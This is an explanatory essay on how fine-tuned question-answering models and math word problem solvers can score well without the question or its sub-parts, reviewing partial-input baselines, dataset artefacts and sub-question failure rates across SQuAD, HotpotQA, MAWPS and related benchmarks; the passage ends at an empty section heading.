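# Right answers without the question, wrong answers to its parts: how fine-tuned question-answering models fail at multi-step reasoning

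## What is a multi-hop question, and how is reasoning tested?

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing in which a program answers questions asked in ordinary language. Since about 2018 the leading programs have been language models, neural networks that learn by predicting words in large bodies of text. Researchers compare these models by counting how many questions they answer correctly in datasets with known answers. This score does not show how a model reached its answers.

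That gap matters most for questions whose answer depends on several facts in sequence, because their writers intend them to test reasoning. Two experimental findings suggest that they often fail to do so. Some models still answer correctly after the question is deleted, and some that correctly answer a question needing two facts give wrong answers when asked for each fact separately. The usual explanation for both is that the models use a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question's writer intended.

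### Fine-tuning and reading comprehension

Most of the models in the early experiments went through two rounds of training, pre-training and fine-tuning, a recipe that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made standard. In pre-training, the BERT model processed about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia and learned to fill in hidden words. In fine-tuning, the developer continues to train all of the network's parameters on labelled examples of one task. Half an hour on one of Google's specialised processors was enough to turn BERT into a question-answering model. Fine-tuning trains the network to give the labelled answers but doesn't control how it reaches them, so if the examples contain an accidental regularity that predicts the answer (an artefact), the network can learn that instead of the task.

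Many of these experiments test reading comprehension by span selection. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains over 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

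BERT handles this by packing the question and the passage into one sequence. The network computes a vector $T_i$ for each word $i$ of the passage, and fine-tuning adds a start vector $S$. The probability that the answer begins at word $i$ is then

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the words of the passage. An end vector does the same job for the answer's last word. The question enters only through its influence on the vectors $T_i$. Blank it out and the network still computes a vector for every word of the passage and can still pick a span, which is why deleting the question is a workable experiment at all.

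Two scores are standard for short answers. Suppose the reference answer is "King Charles III" and the model returns "Charles III", a pair that Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, use to explain why they prefer the more forgiving score. Exact match demands identical wording (apart from punctuation and articles), so it gives 0. F1 measures word overlap. Both of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 1; the model found two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

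$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.8$$

A dataset's score is the average over all its questions.

### From one hop to two

The precipitation question is single-hop because one passage answers it. A multi-hop question needs two or more facts, and the reader typically needs one to find the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" This divides into two sub-questions, "who is the singer and songwriter of Radiohead?" and "when was Thom Yorke born?" Yorke, the answer to the first, is the bridge entity, and the original question never names him.

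*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) notes that a "hop" is a move between documents in some datasets and between sections of one long document in others. Its own definition takes a question $q$, a set of contexts $C$ and an answer $a$, and requires that some subset $P \subseteq C$ with more than one member entail that $a$ answers $q$. The members of $P$, placed in order, form a reasoning chain, and each step in the chain is a hop.

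As written, the definition is too broad. If one paragraph entails the answer by itself, then that paragraph plus any other also entails it, so the question counts as multi-hop. The definition omits the condition that no single context is enough, though Mavi and colleagues do list it among the difficulties of building a dataset. Their example asks who was president of the United States in the year World War II began. Answering it seems to require combining two facts from separate articles, but one article is enough if it mentions Roosevelt's presidency and the start of the war together. Whether a question is multi-hop therefore depends partly on the passages that come with it.

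Much of the argument about multi-hop reasoning has centered on the HotpotQA dataset, which is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) presents a question-answering system built on knowledge graphs and evaluates it on 500 HotpotQA questions. Yang and colleagues built the dataset from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and the hyperlinks in them. If article A links to article B, the subject of B can usually serve as a bridge entity. Crowd workers saw both paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences supporting the answer. Roughly a quarter of the questions instead compare two entities of the same kind, such as the number of NBA teams Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant had played for. The dataset has 112,779 questions.

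In the version most relevant to the experiments on shortcuts, the model receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are the paragraphs the crowd worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which Yang and colleagues retrieved from Wikipedia with a word-matching search that used the question as the query. The distractors therefore tend to share words with the question without answering it.

Yang and colleagues noticed that some comparison questions allow a shortcut: "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" needs only the article on Iron Maiden. So they also collected yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. They labelled 18,089 training questions as mostly single-hop because samples from the workers who wrote them had mostly needed just one paragraph. For the development and test sets, they kept only questions that their own baseline model had not answered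 correctly with high confidence. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged about 6% answerable from one of the two paragraphs. But this figure is a human judgement about which paragraphs contain the evidence, and a statistical model may be able to answer correctly with much less than that evidence.

### Deleting the question

In a question-removed test, the model sees everything except the question. Its score means little without two others for comparison, the score of the same kind of model on the full input and the score of a blind baseline. A blind baseline is a crude rule that ignores the question, such as always giving the most frequent answer, picking a random span, or returning the first person's name in the passage (a rule that Sen and Saffari tried). The margin over the blind baseline measures how much the model gets from the rest of the input, and the shortfall from the full-input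 score measures how much the question adds. Datasets with deliberately unanswerable questions need extra care, because a program that always declines to answer gets all of those questions right.

There are two ways to run the test. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the more common one, in which researchers keep only a chosen part of the input in every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the reduced examples, and test it on the reduced test set. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) uses a variant that keeps each passage and its answer but assigns a random question, so the architecture needs no changes. Either way, the model never gets a useful question, so a high score shows that the dataset's passages and answers contain enough regularity to reach that score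 without one.

Sen and Saffari instead fine-tuned models on complete examples and removed the question only at test time. This tests the kind of model people actually use, but the result is harder to interpret. The model never saw an input without a question during training, so its score could fall because information is missing or just because the input is unfamiliar. If the score barely falls, the model has learned to guess fairly well without the question, but this doesn't show that it guesses when given one.

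Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 70% accuracy when trained on hypotheses alone, against 91% when trained on both sentences. These scores alone don't show that the model trained on both sentences gets most of its correct answers by ignoring the premise.

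Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether full-input models ignore the premise when they could answer without it. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and changing the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara turns a contradiction into an entailment. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which is now wrong. The full-input models mostly got the new label right. Across 600 edited examples, half of them from a related task, accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change. It was 42% for neutral pairs turned into entailments, which is not far above chance for three labels (and somewhat at odds with the paper's summary that accuracy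 was consistently above 70%). These numbers are for sentence pairs and needn't carry over to multi-hop questions, but in both cases, showing that an example can be answered from part of the input does not show that a model given the whole input ignores the rest.

A low score with the question removed doesn't prove that a dataset tests reasoning. Feng and colleagues built a version of the same inference task with a code word in each sentence. Code word A in the premise and B in the hypothesis always meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, A with D meant neither, and so on, with the combinations chosen so that neither code word alone gave any information about the answer. In a more extreme version, the nine code-word pairs are the whole dataset. This dataset passes the deletion test because a model that sees only one word of each pair can do no better than chance, but it is worthless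 because a model that sees both words gets everything right without understanding anything.

Multi-hop questions are open to a milder version of this problem. A model could answer the Radiohead question by finding the only birth date in the ten paragraphs, without ever identifying Thom Yorke. Its score should still fall when the question is removed, because it needs the question to determine that the answer is a birth date. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) calls the general case "disconnected reasoning", in which a model does not use one supporting fact to select and use the other. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) reports that removing logical words lowered a baseline model's HotpotQA score by only 2.3%, while scrambling the words of the passages lowered it by 63%. To test whether a model can answer the individual hops, an experimenter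 has to ask about them directly.

### Asking for the parts

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, did so for HotpotQA's bridge questions. A small model proposed where to cut each question, hand-written rules turned the pieces into two sub-questions, and a heuristic picked out the bridge entity from the titles of the two relevant paragraphs. The bridge entity is the answer to the opening sub-question. The other sub-question has the bridge entity filled in, and its answer is the answer to the whole. Annotators checked and corrected 1,000 of these sets. The quantity of interest is the sub-question failure rate:

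$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{multi-hop questions answered correctly, with at least one sub-question wrong}}{\text{multi-hop questions answered correctly}}$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 multi-hop questions correctly but misses one or both sub-questions for 24 of those 60, the rate is 24/60, or 40%. The 40 multi-hop questions it got wrong are not counted. Tang and colleagues found rates of 49.8% to 60.4% for three leading systems of the time, using exact match to score answers.

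The rate depends on what counts as right. Exact match marks "Charles III" wrong if the expected answer is "King Charles III", even though both name the same person. Tang and colleagues therefore also counted an answer as correct if its F1 exceeded 0.8, or if its F1 exceeded 0.6 and one of the two strings contained the other, a condition "Charles III" meets.

Even a model that reasons will sometimes answer a multi-hop question correctly but get one of its parts wrong. Suppose a model gets one single-hop question in ten wrong, and these errors are independent of each other and of its success on the whole question. It would then get at least one part wrong in $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the two-hop questions it answers correctly. A model that builds its answers from the parts should do somewhat better, since getting the whole question right is evidence that it had the parts. So a rate of 10 or 15%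 would be weak evidence of anything, but a rate around half is hard to explain by ordinary errors, unless fine-tuning on long questions has made the model generally bad at short ones.

Even then, a high rate can mean two things. The model may have taken a shortcut, reaching the answer without the bridge entity. Or it may have found the bridge entity while processing the full question but failed to find it from the shorter, reworded one. A low rate is also inconclusive. Tang and colleagues suggest that their metric can help ensure that a model which answers the full question and both parts went through the intended steps. This seems too strong, because a model could name Yorke when asked, give his birthday when asked, and still answer the combined question by picking the only date in the text.

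### Three claims

People discussing these experiments tend to conflate three claims: that the dataset has artefacts, that the model uses them, and that the model cannot reason.

If a model trained without questions clearly beats the blind baseline, the dataset has artefacts, but this result does not support any conclusion about normally trained models.

To show that a model uses the artefacts, an experimenter has to change the model's input. The experimenter can keep the suspected cue and change what the correct answer depends on, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, or remove the cue without changing the correct answer. If the model's answers follow the cue, the model was relying on it. The sub-question failure rate is less direct evidence, because it shows that the model answered some whole questions correctly but got their parts wrong.

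Neither test shows that the model cannot reason, which is a much harder claim to support. Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. If the relevant context is hidden, the person has to cheat to score well, but if they see everything, they may still learn to do the task properly. A model's use of a shortcut shows what it learned from data that offered one, but it might have learned something else from better data. Claims that a model can reason need the same caution, because Srikanth and Rudinger regard using the full input as necessary for real inference but do not claim that it is sufficient.

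## Can models find an answer in a passage without the question?

The closest precedent for the question-removed test comes from natural language inference, where a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise and should, in principle, need to read both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from more varied sources, it scored 54% on one test set and 52% on the other, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

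The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many made a sentence false by adding a negation, so "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction. Many made a sentence true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For the sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose that the caption didn't mention. Some of these habits may have come from the workers' instructions, which included an example where two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors" in the true sentence and puppies ran "to catch a stick" in the one that might be true.

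In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their network, which was given only the hypothesis, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI (69% against 34%). On one dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published score for a model given both sentences (80.6%). On the other four, it did no better than guessing the most common label, so artefacts of this kind are common but not universal.

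Ordinary models, which read the whole input, don't necessarily get their scores the same way. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. A leading model that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the former and 72.7% on the latter, and they inferred that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The inference is weak because examples without giveaway words may be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is far above chance for three labels. The premise-editing experiments by Srikanth and Rudinger described above are a more direct test, and there the models mostly did use the premise.

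The gap between partial-input and full-input scores can also be small because the model does poorly even with the full input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a later dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a current model. In its second round, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. Removing the premise made little difference only because the model had barely managed the task with it. Hypothesis-only models remain in use, now partly to help correct other models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one as part of a method for making the main model less dependent on artefacts.

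### Training on the wrong questions

Kaushik and Lipton trained passage-only reading comprehension models with the randomly assigned questions described above. They also trained question-only models by keeping the question and scrambling the passage. Where a model had to pick its answer out of the passage, they filled the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. They used three neural networks of the time, none of which was a pre-trained language model like BERT.

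Four of the five datasets, SQuAD and three fill-in-the-blank tests, contain real text. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences from a story and removes a word from the next one. CNN removes a name from a summary sentence attached to a news article. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the opening of one news article and supplies a second article about the same events. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD's, which are F1 scores.

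| Dataset | Full input | Passage only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 14.8 | 4.0 |

The question seems to matter least in Who-did-What. A model that never saw a useful question still named the right person more than half the time, from an average of 3.5 candidates. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models memorised facts about particular people, since the names in this dataset are real. CNN's creators had replaced every name with an arbitrary label to prevent this, and there the passage-only score was 39.5 points below the full score. Kaushik and Lipton call CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they tested. That comparison seems right, but the passage-only score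 was still 38.3%, while a random pick from the 26 labelled entities in an average CNN article would be right about 4% of the time. The article alone therefore rules out many of the candidates, perhaps because a summary sentence usually mentions the story's main character.

They were more impressed with SQuAD, where the passage-only model got an F1 of 14.8 and matched the reference answer exactly 10.9% of the time. The low score is partly built into the dataset. SQuAD has several questions for most paragraphs, usually with different answers, and a model that can't see the question gives them all the same answer. If a paragraph has five questions with five different answers, that answer can be right for at most 20% of them. Compared with that limit, 10.9% is fairly good. So models do need the questions in SQuAD, but the low score doesn't mean that the paragraphs give no hint about which phrases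 are likely to be answers.

Kaushik and Lipton's fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 artificial tasks. A program generated the short stories and questions for each task from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Kaushik and Lipton report passage-only accuracy above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks (one of these appears as exactly 50% after rounding). On tasks 13 and 20, the passage-only model did as well as the full model, at 94% and 100%. Several bAbI tasks have yes/no answers, where random guessing gets 50%, so the count of 14 needs careful interpretation. The passage-only model also matched or beat the full model on tasks 3 and 16, but the full model scored only 39% and 48% on them.

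Task 2 matters more for multi-hop reasoning because its questions require two supporting facts. The full model answered all of them correctly, and the passage-only model answered 86% correctly. A program that generates stories can easily make one place or object the likely answer, whatever the question is.

### Fine-tuned BERT with a shortened question

Sen and Saffari fine-tuned one BERT model on each of five datasets, using the full questions. They then tested each model with the first half of every question, with only the first word, and with no question. For comparison, they wrote two rules that need no training. The first-word rule returns the first person in the passage if the question begins with "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". The person rule ignores the question and always returns the first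 person. All scores are F1.

| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No words | First-word rule | Person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 24.1 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 | 6.0 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |

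In the SQuAD row, the score falls as the question gets shorter, as expected, but oddly more than doubles when the last remaining word is removed. Taken at face value, this means a BERT model can answer half of SQuAD without seeing the question, and does better than when it sees only "Who" or "When".

Sen and Saffari used a different version of SQuAD from Kaushik and Lipton, which explains the result. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowd workers wrote them to look like the answerable ones and made sure that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. On these questions, a model scores 1 if it abstains and 0 if it returns any answer. In the development set, which Sen and Saffari used for testing, 5,945 of the 11,873 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 50.1,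 slightly more than the 49.5 that the BERT model scored without questions.

Some arithmetic shows how little guessing this leaves room for. Let $a$ be the share of inputs on which the model abstains, and let $f$ be its average F1 on answerable questions when it does answer. With the question gone, the model can't tell which questions were answerable, so $a$ should be about the same for both kinds. Then

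$$0.501\,a + 0.499\,(1-a)\,f = 0.495$$

If $f$ is 0.148, the F1 of Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model on the original SQuAD, then $a$ is 98.6%. Even if $f$ were 0.5, which is implausibly high, $a$ would be 97.6%. In either case, the model almost always returned no answer when there was no question to answer, which is sensible. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise "primarily" to unanswerable questions, but they still list it among the results showing that models can return correct answers without the question.

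The one-word score is the more worrying of the two. The model would name someone even when the question was only the word "Who". Its overall F1 of 22.8 means that it abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable questions, since abstaining on half would alone have earned 25 points.

The same problem affects the two rules. If the person rule always returned a name, it would score zero on the unanswerable half of SQuAD and would need an F1 of about 53 on the other half to reach 26.7 overall. That can't be right for a rule that answers every question with the first person in the paragraph. Presumably the rule returned an empty answer whenever the paragraph named no one, which counts as correct when the question is unanswerable. If so, its 26.7 mostly reflects how many SQuAD paragraphs mention no people.

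The other rows have the same problem, because Sen and Saffari included unanswerable questions in all five datasets. According to *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, 20% of QuAC's questions are unanswerable, and BERT's score on QuAC without questions was 20.2. In a separate experiment on TriviaQA, Sen and Saffari's model had an F1 of 46.8 on answerable questions and 58.7 overall. Even if the model handled every unanswerable question perfectly, at least 22% of the questions must be unanswerable to raise the average that much. Abstaining could therefore account for most of the 30.4 points that the model scored on TriviaQA without questions. The "no words" column would measure guessing only if it excluded the unanswerable questions.

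Knowing when to abstain is a useful skill in itself. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests it on 16 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and reports that language models built for step-by-step reasoning still do badly on unanswerable questions.

### How a few words can be enough

Datasets in which every question has an answer give cleaner evidence on shortened questions. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) gave BiDAF, a pre-BERT model, only the first one, two or four words of each question. On the original SQuAD, its F1 was 77.2 with the full question, 44.6 with four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. The single word seems to have helped very little, since Kaushik and Lipton's different model got 14.8 with no useful question. On TriviaQA, BiDAF's score fell from 49.3 to 12.5 with one word, a much steeper drop than Sen and Saffari found for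 BERT. Sen and Saffari suggest that BERT may have overfitted more. The unanswerable questions in their version of TriviaQA seem to me a simpler explanation.

Sugawara and colleagues describe how models can still answer some questions that have been cut down to their opening words. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The word "when" calls for a date, and the passage contains only one, November 2014. BiDAF returned that date when given only "when" from the question. This works only if the opening of the question reveals the type of the answer and the passage contains few things of that type.

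Both conditions hold to an extreme degree in QAngaroo, a multi-hop dataset whose questions are supposed to require chaining facts from several documents. Its questions are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first token is the relation, which specifies the kind of answer needed. BiDAF's F1 was 49.3 with the full question and 47.5 with that token alone. It could therefore get nearly all of its score without knowing whom the question was about, so chaining facts can have contributed little. This is evidence about what BiDAF learned and how well a model can score on QAngaroo without the name, but it doesn't limit how useful the full questions could be, since a better model might have used the name to get many of the remaining questions right.

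Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, found the same influences in DROP, a dataset whose questions call for arithmetic on numbers in a passage. They gave published models only the first two, three or five words of 6,848 numerical questions, which averaged 12 words. A question asking how many years it took for a population to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100 became "How many years did it" in the five-word version. With five words, most models kept about a third of their correct answers. With three words, the best of them, a program-writing model called NeRd, had an F1 of 15.4, down from 79.0 on the full questions.

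These scores depended on how many numbers the passage contained. When NeRd saw only five words of the question, its F1 was 32.8 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 19.0 on passages with more than 23. With the full question, its scores were almost the same (78.4 and 77.1), so the extra numbers mainly made guessing harder.

Some answers are also common regardless of the passage. The five most frequent answers in DROP cover almost 20% of the data. Given only two words of the question, NeRd matched the reference answer exactly for 17.8% of the questions whose answer was among the ten most frequent, and for 4.2% of the rest. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not test the models with no words, but a score of about 15 out of 79 suggests that these models mostly did need the question. The paper's more dramatic result, that models kept an F1 of 35 to 61 when the question's words were shuffled,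 doesn't show that they can answer without the question, because a shuffled question still contains every number and noun, and a reader can often work out the original.

Position and prominence may also help a model guess, though the evidence for position is mixed. To reduce this risk, Who-did-What excludes some questions that a reader could answer with the first or most frequent name in the passage. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of their test passages but left the questions intact, F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0, which would be surprising if the model relied mainly on position. On TriviaQA, it fell from 58.7 to 38.7. However, TriviaQA's documents average over 700 words, and shuffling a text that long also breaks up its explanations, so the drop could come from lost context as easily as from lost position.

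### What the question adds when there are options

Multiple-choice tests can show which wrong answers a model picks when the question is removed. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) introduced a dataset, OneStopQA, that is especially informative here because its four options, which researchers label A to D, have fixed roles. Option A is correct. Option B reflects a misreading of the part of the passage that contains the answer. Option C draws on another part of the passage and may be true without answering the question. Option D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. For example, one question asks about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The options are to regulate international drugs policy (A), to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca leaves (B), to address the legal status of Bolivia's constitution (C), and to negotiate the extradition of traffickers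 (D).

RoBERTa was trained and tested with and without the question. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model chose each option.

| Input | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Passage and options | 68.8 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 |

Removing the question lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, and option C gained 10.3 of those points. This is expected if the model was using the question, because the question rules out option C, a statement about the wrong part of the passage. Option D hardly gained, because the passage alone rules it out.

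The 68.8% is surprising because if A and C both have support in the passage, a model without the question should find it hard to choose between them, yet it chose A five times as often as C. Berzak and colleagues point out that the correct answer in OneStopQA is always stated in the passage or follows directly from it, while C may only borrow some keywords. I think the options themselves may also have helped, because A and B are about the same part of the passage and so hint at which part the missing question was about. RoBERTa got only 34.7% without the passage or the question, so with the passage it was mostly comparing the options with the text, not just spotting a well-phrased answer.

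On RACE, a larger set of English exam questions written for Chinese students, the model scored 82.9% with the passage, question and options, and 60.8% without the question. RACE's options give away more on their own (the score was 40.0% with neither passage nor question), a problem also found in multiple-choice tests that have no passage. On both datasets, the scores without questions come from models that were also trained without them. They show how well a model can do using only the passage and options, and RoBERTa's shift towards option C suggests that the normally trained model was using more than those.

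### Few recent tests remove the question

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to test models on passage-based benchmarks with the question removed. Researchers now more often remove the passage. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of questions about long documents, average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 when the models had to answer without the document. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested language models on edited Wikipedia passages and excluded every question that a model could answer without the passage. The change makes sense because a large language model has often seen the relevant Wikipedia article in pre-training, so the more pressing concern is that it doesn't need the passage. It also may not have trained on the benchmark's own examples, in which case it has had less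 chance to learn which phrases in a passage tend to be answers.

The nearest recent equivalent changes the question earlier, when a system selects the text that a language model will read. *Sentinel* (2025) presents a method that shortens a document by keeping the sentences most useful for a given question. In one experiment on 100 questions about scientific papers, the selector could keep only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model that read them always saw the true question. The reading model's F1 was 29.6 when the selector had seen that question too, but below 7 when the selector had received a different question about the same paper or a general instruction to summarise. The selector therefore needed the question to find the evidence, but the experiment did not test how well the reading model could guess the answer from the right sentences without the question.

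## Can arithmetic word problems be solved without the question?

A reading comprehension model can guess a likely phrase from the passage when the question is missing. Guessing is harder with an arithmetic word problem, because the answer is usually a number that isn't in the text, and the solver has to work out which numbers to combine and how. The question normally comes last, after a short narrative, so an experimenter can delete it and leave the rest intact.

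Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, ran this test on two English datasets, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218 problems, mostly for the fourth grade or below). The solvers were neural networks that read a problem and write an equation, which counted as correct if it gave the right number. Seq2Seq writes the equation one symbol at a time. GTS builds it as a tree, and Graph2Tree, the leading solver at the time, also represents the text as a graph. All three started from RoBERTa's word vectors. Patel and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and tested the solvers on each part in turn after training them on the other four. They removed the questions from the test problems but left the training problems complete.

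| Solver | MAWPS, full | MAWPS, no question | ASDiv-A, full | ASDiv-A, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree | 88.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 64.4 |
| GTS | 88.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 60.7 |
| Seq2Seq | 86.7 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 58.7 |

The blind baseline always gives the most common equation template, which is an equation with its numbers blanked out, such as "number minus number". It scored 17.7% on MAWPS and 21.2% on ASDiv-A. Graph2Tree scored far higher from the narrative alone, and removing the question lowered its MAWPS score by only 11 points.

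These scores are easier to interpret than those for SQuAD 2.0, because every problem has a numerical answer and a solver can't earn points by abstaining. The solvers also learned to do without the question even though they were given it throughout training. Patel and colleagues point out this difference from hypothesis-only classifiers, which are never given a premise.

### Easy and Hard problems

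To find out how much the full scores depend on problems of this kind, Patel and colleagues labelled a problem Easy if the solver had got it right without the question, and Hard otherwise. They then scored the solver on each group with the question restored. Graph2Tree solved 93.4% of the Easy problems in MAWPS and 71.0% of the Hard ones. Since 77.7% of the problems were Easy, its overall score divides as follows:

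$$0.777 \times 93.4 + 0.223 \times 71.0 \approx 72.6 + 15.8 = 88.4$$

This is close to the reported 88.7. About four-fifths of the problems Graph2Tree solves (72.6 of 88.4 points) are therefore ones it could also solve without the question. On ASDiv-A, the share is a little under three-quarters.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the solvers apply simple heuristics to the narrative. The four-fifths figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Even if success with the question were unrelated to success without it, 77.7% of the successes would fall on Easy problems, because 77.7% of the problems are Easy. Seq2Seq came close to this pattern on MAWPS, where it solved 86.8% of its Easy problems and 86.7% of its Hard ones. Graph2Tree's 22-point gap between the two groups is better evidence, but the Hard problems may also be more difficult for other reasons, as with SNLI.

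The same split also supports the more favourable conclusion that Graph2Tree used the question on most of the problems it couldn't solve without it. Its score on the Hard problems was zero without the question, by definition, and 71.0% with it. Restoring the question gained about 15.8 points on Hard problems and lost about 5.1 on Easy problems that the solver now got wrong. The question therefore changed whether the answer was right on about a fifth of the dataset, which is more than the 11-point difference between the solver's two MAWPS scores suggests.

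### Single words that predict an equation

Patel and colleagues also built a deliberately crude solver to see how little of the text a solver needs to score well. It processes each word separately and starts writing the equation from the average of the results. An attention mechanism then weights how much each word influences the equation. The solver treats the problem as a bag of words, so it can't distinguish "Jack gave Mary" from "Mary gave Jack". With the question included, it scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A.

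The attention weights show how it did this. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house, and the question is how many letters he delivers to 8 houses. The solver put all of its weight on the word "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. Patel and colleagues then changed the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all and the question is how many houses he visits. The solver again put its weight on "every", multiplied 3 by 24 and answered 72 houses.

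The solver had also learned to subtract the second number from the first. When a reworded problem said that Joey had used 4 pens before saying that he started with 9, the solver calculated that he had −5 pens left.

Patel and colleagues claim that a dataset on which such a crude solver gets 78% can't reliably measure the better solvers. They don't claim that the better solvers work this way. Their argument seems right for MAWPS, where Graph2Tree scored only 11 points higher than the crude solver, but it is weaker for ASDiv-A, where the gap was 31 points.

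Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, deleted words from all parts of the problem. They used the Seq2Seq solver, which does have access to word order. Deleting every verb lowered its MAWPS score only from 85.7% to 80.6%, and with the nouns deleted too, it still scored 55.3%. The solver did need some words, since with only the numbers left it scored 12.2%, below the 17.7% for always giving the most common template.

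Newcomb and Kalita argue that a solver given neither nouns nor verbs can't be reasoning about the events in the story, but one of their own examples suggests some caution. In the original problem, Virginia starts with some eggs, Amy takes some away, and the question is how many Virginia ends up with. Deleting the nouns and verbs leaves "with number0 . number1 away . How many with ?" A person familiar with school arithmetic would probably subtract too, because of the word "away".

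Another of their experiments is harder to explain in this way. They removed one word at a time, always choosing the word whose loss reduced the solver's confidence least, until the answer became wrong. In the median problem, this happened only after they had removed 68.1% of the words. In one example, Emily collects some cards, her father gives her more, Bruce has some apples, and the question is how many cards Emily has. The solver was still adding the first two numbers, with over 99% confidence, when the only words left were "Bruce" and "apples", from which nobody could recover the question. However, the procedure selects the deletions that least affect the solver's confidence, so the result is weak evidence of how the solver treats a complete problem.

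### A missing question can be predictable

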